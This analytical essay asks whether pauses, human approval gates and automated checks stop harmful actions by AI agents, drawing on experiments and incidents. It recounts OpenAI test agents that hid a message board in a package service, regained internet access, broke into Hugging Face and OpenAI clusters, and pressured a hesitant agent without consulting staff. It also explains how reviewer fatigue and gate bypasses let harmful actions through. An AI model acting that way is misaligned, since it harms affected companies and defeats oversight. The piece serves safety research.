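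Andrew Rubin, the head of the security company Illumio, told Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) that at this speed organisations no longer have time to detect, investigate and respond before the damage is done. His point is fair for Hugging Face, which could see only the last few days. But OpenAI had more warning, as the first signs reached its staff about six weeks before the break-in. Alerts followed on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and on 5 July, six days before it.

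#### A pause that did not help

OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests for up to two days around 5 July and resumed them on 7 July. The agents had been using an internal package service, meant only for installing software, as a message board. One team had seen this in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert also knew about it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand that the board existed or what it meant. They treated the incident as a fault in one service and repaired that fault. Within a day of the restart, the agents had built a new board and regained internet access.

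This counts against the simplest form of the brake argument. The action stopped after the warning signs had appeared, and the company had people who could interpret them. The pause still failed to prevent the harm, because the people who decided when to restart lacked the information that others in the company had.

A smaller pause, by one of the agents, failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems after noting in its written reasoning that the step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When the first agent hesitated, the question went only to other agents in the same situation, and not to anyone at OpenAI.

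#### What the delay in attribution cost

OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents eleven days after the first recovered action on 9 July, and it did so partly by luck. It had found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some because of the attack.

The delay mattered because Hugging Face could close its own systems but could not switch off the agents. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal networks. By the end, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), had been able to read 956 stored secrets. They would probably have continued without the alert of 19 July, since nothing else had stopped the runs.

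The damage at Hugging Face was serious but limited. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets connected with the test. The company could reverse much of the harm by rebuilding servers and replacing passwords, but it could not undo the copying of private data.

#### Would review of single actions have helped?

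OpenAI's staff were on the loop throughout. If each of the 17,600 actions had instead needed a person's approval, and the reviewer had spent a minute on each, the reviews would have taken about 37 eight-hour working days, even if she had refused nothing. The attack would have lasted more than seven weeks instead of four and a half days. If she had clicked "approve" every half second, she would have added less than two and a half hours.

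The first figure gives the strongest case for review as a brake, because even a reviewer who knew nothing about computer security would have given the rest of the company weeks to notice. But it assumes that the agents couldn't go around the gate, which is generous given that they had already found ways around several technical controls. A reviewer would also be very unlikely to spend a full minute on the ten-thousandth request. A company that tests hundreds of agents at once would be more likely to abandon the gate than to wait seven weeks for its results.

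OpenAI has instead chosen a faster monitor, software that reads the agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI, the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, much longer than the hour allowed for a response.

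That estimate deserves some caution. OpenAI made it after the event, when it had already studied the behaviour closely and used what it learned to improve its monitoring for such behaviour. The estimate also covers only the detection rate, not how staff respond to alerts. On 27 June, OpenAI decided that a genuine alert did not justify stopping a test, and its staff will be more tempted to make the same decision again if the false alarm rate turns out to be high.

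### Which harms announce themselves in time

The cases differ less in how fast the harm came than in where the signs came from and who received them.

| Case | Time in which the harm happened | First usable sign | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | About half an hour to decide on a response | Doubts within minutes, firm evidence after about 23 minutes | Petrov's judgement, and then the absence of any missiles |
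| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | The fall in prices itself | An automatic pause of five seconds, followed by the return of buyers |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | Emails from about an hour and a half before | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Minutes for each computer | The first crashes | CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the update after 78 minutes |
| Replit, 2025 | Probably seconds | The command itself, if anyone had seen it | Recovery of the data afterwards |
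| Hugging Face, 2026 | Under 13 hours for the main escalation | About six weeks before | Hugging Face's response, and OpenAI's shutdown a week later |

A machine can measure most harms that show within seconds, such as a collapsing price or a trading router that buys far more than its customers ordered. A pause of five seconds or a minute can be enough to limit these harms, but only if a program detects them, because a person will usually still be working out what the numbers mean. At that speed, human reviewers can do little except decide when to restart.

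An approval gate works better when warning signs appear within minutes or hours. For example, a colleague may notice that a database is still in use, a radar screen may stay empty, or the first computers to install an update may crash. In these cases, the time a person ordinarily takes to review a decision can be long enough for the sign to appear. With the CrowdStrike update, this is true only for computers that wait while others install it first.

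Some harms stay hidden for weeks or months because each action looks normal and the fault is visible only in the pattern. The false fraud accusations in Michigan are one example. The accused had time to respond, which amounted to a veto window, but this did not reveal the error rate. To reveal it, a delay on each decision would have had to last until the audit, and no agency could hold every case that long. The agents' conduct at OpenAI is another example, at least until July. A reviewer who saw one odd network request in May would have learned little by waiting an hour before approving it, and much more by looking at the other agents' requests.

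### Rescues as a selected sample

People know about Petrov because the alarm was false and the world survived. If an officer waited during a real attack, the story would be very different, and there might be no record of it. The famous cases tend to be rescues in which a pause worked or disasters in which nobody paused. Cases in which a pause made no difference, or in which a system acted at once and no harm followed, receive much less attention.

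News coverage can make pauses look far more effective than they are, because it reports rescues more often than failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 harmful actions each wait an hour for approval and that the wait prevents 20 of them. If newspapers report 15 of the rescues and only 5 of the 980 failures, a reader will conclude that a pause works 75 percent of the time, when the true rate is 2 percent. The two-day pause at OpenAI would probably have gone unnoticed if the agents had not later broken into another company, which forced a detailed inquiry.

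The selection of cases can also make pauses look less effective than they are. When an engineer delays a deletion and someone cancels it the next morning, nobody writes an incident report. Public cases may therefore leave out most of the successes of ordinary review. They can show how a pause succeeds or fails, but we can't estimate the detection rate *q* from them.

Better evidence would have to cover every pause, including those after which nothing happened. Exchanges could provide it because they record each time a safeguard halts trading. Researchers could compare how prices moved after each halt with how they moved after similar falls that narrowly failed to trigger one. That would reveal much more about five-second pauses than the afternoon of 6 May 2010 can. Companies that run AI agents could keep similar records by logging how long each request waited and what happened to it.

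## Do people decide better when they are given more time?

A pause can help even if no warning arrives, as long as the person deciding uses it to think. The information an engineer needs to judge a deletion command may already be on her screen. The question is whether she is more likely to notice it in five minutes than in five seconds.

A simple formula separates the things that matter. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that a reviewer could recognise from the information in front of her. Let *t* be the length of the wait, *x* the share of it that she spends thinking about the request, and *T* the average thinking time she needs to spot a problem that she is able to spot. If she is equally likely to spot it at every moment of thought, she refuses a share

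*r* = *m*(1 − exp(−*xt*/*T*))

of the harmful actions that reach her. Suppose that *m* is 50 percent and *T* is one minute. In a five-minute wait, an engineer who thinks throughout catches almost the full 50 percent. One who gives the request a tenth of her attention catches 20 percent, and one who goes to lunch catches none. No wait raises *r* above *m*, because an engineer who has never heard of the server will not recognise its name after an hour either.

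### Time pressure and anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer you see. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time weakens it. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a course. For each student, participants saw ten facts, such as past failures and weekly hours of study, and a simple statistical model's prediction. The researchers told participants that the model was right 85 percent of the time, to encourage them to rely on it. In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction.

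Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. They rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with about a tenth of the other predictions regardless of how long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with the model.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each person judged only two reversed predictions at each length of time, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from fifteen extra seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. The researchers had also chosen 10 seconds as roughly the least time the task required, so the result is better evidence that rushing people harms their decisions than that making them wait improves them.

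A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. This time participants saw three facts about each student that the model lacked, so they had knowledge to add. Some groups got 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high.

| Group | Time when the model's confidence was low | Correct when the model was wrong and its confidence low | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
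| No model prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Prediction, same time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Prediction, time set at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Prediction, time set by confidence | 25 seconds | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone made almost no difference. Telling people that the model's confidence was low helped, but no group saw the confidence without the matching time limits, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first row is the most important for approval gates, because an engineer at a gate always sees the agent's proposal before she starts thinking about the decision. With the same 25 seconds, people who had not seen the wrong prediction did 24 points better than people who had.

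### Waiting before the advice appears

A pause can also come before the machine answers, while the person has only her own view of the problem. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. Park's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes online and in-person studies in which people made simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help. When the algorithm was slower, they followed good advice more and bad advice "somewhat less". The drop in following bad advice is the effect that would stop a harmful action, and it was the weaker of the two. In interviews, in-person participants often said they used the wait to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

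*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a wait as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick judgement and push people to reason. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered advice that was right in three cases out of four. In the waiting condition, participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. In another condition, they had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and in the third they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

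When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice and explanation immediately followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent across the three forcing designs. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent to 27 percent with the forcing designs, but people with no AI reached 49 percent on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly, though the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. It therefore does not show separately that the 30-second wait works.

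Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 56 percent without forcing and 57 percent with it. Since a quarter of the advice was bad, these averages imply that accuracy on good advice fell from about 72 to 67 percent. People who thought harder rejected more bad advice and more good advice, so both the detection rate *q* and the false alarm rate *f* rose.

In the storage example, a reviewer with the first group's rates would refuse 36 percent of harmful deletions and 28 percent of harmless ones. By the formula 50*q* − 95*f*, she would leave the company $8.60 worse off per proposal than it would be with no review. With forcing, she would refuse 52 percent and 33 percent, and the loss would shrink to $5.35. An engineer who knows her own servers would presumably refuse far fewer harmless commands than a layperson guessing at carbohydrates. But more thought is not in itself an improvement if it mainly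 makes a reviewer more suspicious.

The gains also went mostly to people who enjoy demanding mental work, as measured by a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that surveys its reviewers has a reason to remove the designs that help.

### Experiments with language models

The advice in these older studies came from a simulation or a small statistical model and fitted in a few lines, whereas a language model can generate a long argument for its proposal. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness greatly changed how long people took over each decision but did not meaningfully improve their average accuracy. People followed the AI more often, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their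 reliance on right ones. The logged time a reviewer spent looking at a request is therefore a poor measure of how well she judged it.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to complete writing and advice tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software held back each reply so that it began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whatever the delay. But they rated the replies as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds (about 6.1 on a seven-point scale) than after 2 seconds (5.8), and many took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

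The experiment did not measure whether people's final answers improved, but its result points to a danger. A delay can make a proposal look more carefully considered even when it adds nothing to the proposal. An engineer who waits ten minutes for an agent's request may assume the agent spent that time checking for backups.

Other experiments found the reverse. Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* reports that across nine studies with 1,928 participants, people consistently thought less of an algorithm's predictions when they arrived slowly. The journal article on those studies, *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), suggests that people think prediction is easy for a machine, so they don't take slowness as a sign of care. They may think drafting a reply to a friend is harder, which would explain why the results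 for GPT-4o were different. In both cases, people drew conclusions about the machine from the wait, when they could have been examining its answer.

The experiment closest to reviewing an agent used questions instead of a timer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, showed 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task before they decided whether to accept the result. One group had to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add to mental effort, although participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises, which presumably took longest, appeared to be ineffective or even harmful.

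A bad writing plan only leaves its user with some editing to do, so the stakes were far lower than with a production database. Still, the result suggests that what a reviewer does during a pause matters more than how long it lasts. For the storage agent, the equivalent question might be "What assumptions about who uses the volume does this command rely on?"

### Elapsed time and time spent thinking

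A timer sets *t* in the formula but leaves *x* to the reviewer, and the experiments suggest that *x* can be low. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay in the GPT-4o experiment, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds rather than 20. In the first student experiment, Rastogi and colleagues asked participants how often they had used all the time available. Fifteen of the 47 answered "frequently" and eight answered "rarely" or "never", although nobody could leave a case early.

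Older research on computer response times helps explain this. According to guidelines cited by Tan and colleagues, a wait of about one second preserves the flow of thought, attention drifts after about ten seconds, and people become likely to switch tasks at around fifteen. A person waiting for a button to unlock has no particular reason to keep thinking about the request. She may answer a message and come back after the timer has run out, when the details are no longer fresh. She would then have spent less time on the decision than if the button had worked at once.

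Delays can also irritate people. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays made people less engaged, more uncomfortable and less willing to talk to the same virtual character again. Frustration was rarer with GPT-4o, where 7 percent of those who noticed a delay complained of it, but those participants were paid for a single session of about 25 minutes. An engineer who faces the same delay thirty times a day has more reason to resent it and look for a way around it.

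This is a problem for the brake argument, which claims that a single wait both lets information arrive and gives people time to think. A colleague may take forty minutes to notice new orders in a database, but hardly anyone deliberates about one command for that long. The reviewer's attention will usually have lapsed by the time a warning sign appears.

### Waiting periods for handguns

The best-known evidence that delay alone can prevent irreversible harm comes from gun laws. Some American states make buyers wait several days between paying for a handgun and collecting it. Nobody has to reconsider the purchase during that time, so the wait is a timed delay as defined here, even where the state also checks the buyer's record.

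In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin compared death rates across states as waiting-period laws took effect and ended after 1970. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. They also used the federal Brady Act as a natural experiment. In 1994, it imposed a temporary waiting period on states that had none, so a state's own politics or crime rate is less likely to explain both the law and the fall in deaths.

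The finding about homicide is open to dispute. The Brady Act also introduced background checks in many of the same states, so the wait was not the only change. Ludwig and Cook studied the same law in 2000 and found no clear effect on homicides, but they did find fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over. That fall was greater where the law introduced both a wait and a check than where it introduced only a check. The evidence for delay is more consistent for suicide, where the buyer and the victim are the same person and a crisis may pass within days.

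These studies measure deaths, which makes them more relevant to irreversible harm than ratings of a chatbot. But they don't show that buyers reasoned better. A buyer's anger or despair may have faded, or she may never have gone back for the gun.

### Drug approvals near a deadline

Drug approvals offer a test of how deadlines affect expert reviewers' decisions. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to fixed deadlines for decisions on new drugs, and many approvals come in the last weeks before a deadline. In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The odds that the manufacturer would withdraw the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the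 FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high.

Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very imprecise. The confidence interval for the first ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis showed no significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the association still held.

Even if the finding holds, the deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until last, in which case the late approvals would have had more problems under any timetable. A drug that the FDA approved just before its deadline had also been under review for longer than one it approved months earlier. If the deadline did harm, it did so by rushing the last few weeks of work, and the earlier months of review did not make up for that.

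### From impulsive buyers to reviewers of a machine's proposal

Waiting periods work on people who are about to act on an impulse of their own. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) distinguishes friction that gives a person time to cool down from friction that interrupts behaviour on autopilot. The model is conceptual and the paper does not test it, but the distinction shows where the comparison with gun buyers fails. Someone in a rage often knows, or will know within a few days, that she should not do what she is about to do. In the formula's terms, her *m* is high, and time alone is enough for her to act on what she knows.

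If the engineer approves the command to delete the production database, it is because she did not read it closely or did not know what the server was for, not because she had an urge to delete it. Waiting an hour fixes neither problem, and the agent's mistake will still be in its proposal. The 17 percent fall in homicides therefore does not indicate how many harmful commands a timer would stop. The people who saw wrong predictions about students are a better comparison, and extra seconds alone did little to help them.

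The evidence on impulsive choices does apply when the reviewer herself wants the action. For example, an engineer might tell an agent at 3 a.m. to wipe a malfunctioning server and then be asked to confirm the command. She understands it, but she is tired and angry. Waiting until 9 a.m. could change her answer even if she learned nothing new about the server.

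## Does the reviewer add anything beyond the delay?

An engineer who tells an agent to wipe a server knows what she is approving when it asks her to confirm. But most approval prompts concern steps the agent chose, and they interrupt someone busy with other work. Claude Code is a software-writing agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a harmful step in such prompts.

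### One dangerous command in each session

A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

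The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a language model judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any command, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the check missed, but they refused only 6. Most of the commands they caught were ones the check also caught.

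The testers also got worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

In the storage example, harmful deletions cost the company an average of $50 per proposal. Before subtracting the costs of false alarms and delay, a detection rate of 13.6 percent saves $6.80 of that, 5 percent saves $2.50, and 89 percent saves $44.50. Adding a tester to the check would save another 28 cents, which would pay for 17 seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

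### How far the result carries

An engineer guarding her own systems would probably catch more than 13.6 percent. The testers had no data to lose, and they couldn't recognise the name of an important server because none of the servers was theirs. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the figures when it made auto mode the default. It doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands or how varied they were, which matters because a check tends to do best on the kinds of command its designers had in mind. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that the check is better than constant prompting, but pointed out that it still lets 11 percent of the dangerous commands through and asked for more independent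 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Two missing measurements limit what the experiment can show about the brake argument. Anthropic reports no review times, so nobody can tell whether the 143 testers who refused paused longer than the 910 who approved. It also reports no false alarm rate for this comparison. A tester who refused 13.6 percent of all prompts at random would have the same detection rate and, in the storage example, would cost the company $6.12 per proposal.

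Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

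### Commands, plans and consequences

Users of Claude Code reject 3 percent of single permission prompts, but 39 percent of whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 3 percent figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The 3 percent alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The contrast with plans shows that the same users are willing to refuse, but that contrast has other explanations. Someone may reject a sound plan because she wants a different design, but she seldom has an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder. A plan also comes before the work starts, when she is still thinking about what she wants, and it usually explains the agent's intentions in ordinary language.

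More time won't help a reviewer recognise harm that the approval prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

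Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment that described each action in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and payments. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were unrequested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to review every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones and approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. They spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds on each action.

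Eight seconds is too short for much outside information to arrive, so nearly all of that protection came from judgement. The rate isn't directly comparable with 13.6 percent, because the tasks were different and nobody had to read code. The participants also faced only 18 prompts, while a real assistant might send that many in a morning.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

The fall from 17 to 5 percent is what approval fatigue would produce. It agrees with older research, summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it returns and monitor automation less closely when they have other tasks. The size of the effect is less certain because Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who had been clicking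 quickly all along.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Some of them may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment mattered. Automation bias is another likely cause. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of it. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors when they follow the machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Approving an agent's harmful command is a commission error, at least when something on the screen shows the harm.

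Rest would not cure automation bias, and training may not either. Green cites research in which it persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People can also be wrong to overrule a system. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which leads to more detention. Several studies found that the judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. A reviewer's willingness to disagree therefore doesn't show that she is good at her job.

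Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence does not support them. Twenty of the policies restrict only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone sign off on each decision. Stricter policies require "meaningful" oversight by a reviewer who has the authority to disagree, understands the system and weighs all the relevant information. None of these criteria covers how long the reviewer takes, so the policies treat review as a source of judgement and don't guarantee the delay that the brake argument relies on. Green also objects that oversight gives officials a false sense of security, which makes them more willing to adopt a faulty system. A company might similarly give an AI agent access to its production servers because someone has to click "approve".

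Most of Green's evidence comes from algorithms that give advice about people, such as risk scores. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the concern to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an agent is usually also using it to do her own work, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them. As she does less of the work herself, she loses the skills and the knowledge of the system she needs to notice errors. They take this idea from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

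This decline differs from approval fatigue, which a reviewer can recover from by taking a break. A reviewer who has not configured a server herself for two years needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write requests that discourage scrutiny.

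In their position paper, they say the evidence that extended use of agents weakens people's skills is still emerging. Anthropic's experiment doesn't test this, since a decline within one session can't show what happens over years. The position paper suggests that a company could look for a long-term decline by recording whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The swapped command in Anthropic's experiment was a planted error.

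### When more review is less safe

If attention runs out, a company can make itself less safe by asking for more approvals. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this could happen in a simulation. An automated guard gives each of 125 proposed actions a risk score. It sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer and lets the rest run. After *n* reviews, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

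max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches everything in her first 25 reviews. Each further review then costs her two percentage points, until she reaches a floor of 20 percent after 65 reviews.

Lowering the guard's threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. Safety rises at first, because fewer of the guard's own mistakes get through, then falls as the reviewer becomes overloaded.

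| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, so the inverted U follows from the assumption. Its starting point looks far too generous, because Turan's reviewer catches more when exhausted than Anthropic's testers did when fresh. The set of actions is also unusual, since Turan labelled about two-thirds of them dangerous.

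The result also depends on the guard's ability to tell risky actions from safe ones. If it picked actions at random, sending the reviewer more of them would never reduce the total caught, because even a tired reviewer catches a few. The total can fall when her attention goes to requests that are less likely to be harmful.

A reviewer can catch more harmful actions by reviewing fewer requests, even if she misses most of them from the start. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions a day, 5 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches harmful ones at Anthropic's rates, 17 percent in her first 50 reviews each day and 5 percent afterwards. If she reviews all 100, she catches an average of 0.55 harmful deletions a day. If a filter sends her only the 20 riskiest, including 4 of the harmful ones, she catches 0.68. The filter makes review slightly safer with a fifth of the work, but either way, more than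 4 of the 5 harmful deletions go through on average.

An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, she approves the malicious one 40 percent of the time. The attack fails if the guard sends only 26 percent, until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

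### Tests of the automated check

A check that catches 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands may do much worse when the danger is less clear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17 percent). It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

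An independent test found far more misses. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. The check failed to stop 81 percent of the actions that went too far. One reason is that more than a third of the agent's 253 actions bypassed it. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without the check, and the agent could often do the same damage that way. Among the 160 actions the check did examine, it missed 70 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 32 percent of the harmless ones.

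Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the difficulty of their tasks, which they made hard on purpose. They published in April 2026, before Anthropic announced further improvements. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had attacked the check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's changes in response cut the check's miss rate on those examples from 12 to 7 percent. Those figures measure resistance to attack, so they don't show whether the check handles ambiguous instructions better than it did in April.

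Performance also varies with the model that does the checking. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether such models take account of what someone has authorised. On 24 pairs of related requests, a small model judged both requests correctly in 4 pairs, while a larger version of the same model did so in 23.

Like the human reviewer, a check that reads only the command cannot determine what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary build files. It deletes only those files in one project, but the same command deletes the source code and its history in another project where someone has written the build instructions differently.

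Wu and colleagues built a system that runs each command in an isolated container, records the effects and shows them to a language model. If the model objects, the system restores the container to its earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command called a tool that destroyed files. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks, compared with 35 to 94 percent for six existing systems. Auto mode was one of the six, although they ran it with another company's model as the judge. Their system blocked only 1 percent of matching tasks in which the tool was safe.

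A trial run in a container can reveal warning signs that appear only after an action, which an ordinary pause cannot do. This works only for effects that stay inside the container, so it would not help with sending an email or making a payment.

### Quick approval, careful review, delay and automation

The experiments support the brake argument's premise that reviewers often judge badly, but not its premise that review is slow. In the storage example, if warnings take two hours on average to arrive, the delay from a prompt that an engineer approves in two seconds is worth about 1.4 cents. Even the testers' poor judgement was worth $6.80, before counting any false alarms. When approval is quick, review offers little protection, and almost all of it comes from the occasional refusal.

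Under the same assumptions, a timed delay with no reviewer would match the testers' average after about 18 minutes and their late-session rate after 6 minutes. It would take about 4.4 hours to match the check's 89 percent.

The table below compares the four arrangements in the storage example. Its detection and false alarm rates come from the experiments where available. The false alarm rate for quick approval is 3 percent, the share of prompts that Claude Code users reject. This assumes that the testers would have refused about the same share of harmless commands.

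| Arrangement | Harmful deletions stopped | Harmless deletions stopped | Net gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval, average over a session | 13.6% | 3% | $4 |
| Quick approval, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | −$0.35 |
| Careful review, at the rates of Yan's participants | 60% | 6% | $24, before the reviewer's time |
| Timed delay of 3.2 hours | 80% | None, by assumption | $24 |
| Automated check, clearly dangerous commands | 89% | 0.4% | $44 |
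| Automated check, ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% | −$15 |

The rates come from different tasks, so the table can't show which arrangement is best in general. The 80 percent figure for a timed delay is an assumption about how quickly warnings arrive and whether someone acts on them. The last row overstates the harm from false alarms because it assumes that when a deletion is blocked, the work never gets done. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

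Still, the value of each arrangement varies widely. A check is worth $44 per proposal or costs $15, depending on whether the danger is visible in the command. Human approval is worth $24 or slightly less than zero, and much of that difference probably comes from the number of prompts and the information they contain.

A good check also reduces the benefit of a delay. Once a check has stopped 89 percent of the harmful deletions, the rest cost an average of $5.50 per proposal. At $5 an hour, even a short wait would then cost more than it saved. Waiting would be worthwhile only if a harmful deletion cost more than about $1,800, not the $1,000 assumed so far. This suggests reserving timed delays for the few actions with the largest possible losses, provided that the harmful deletions the check misses are as likely as others to produce a warning.

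### What a reviewer may know

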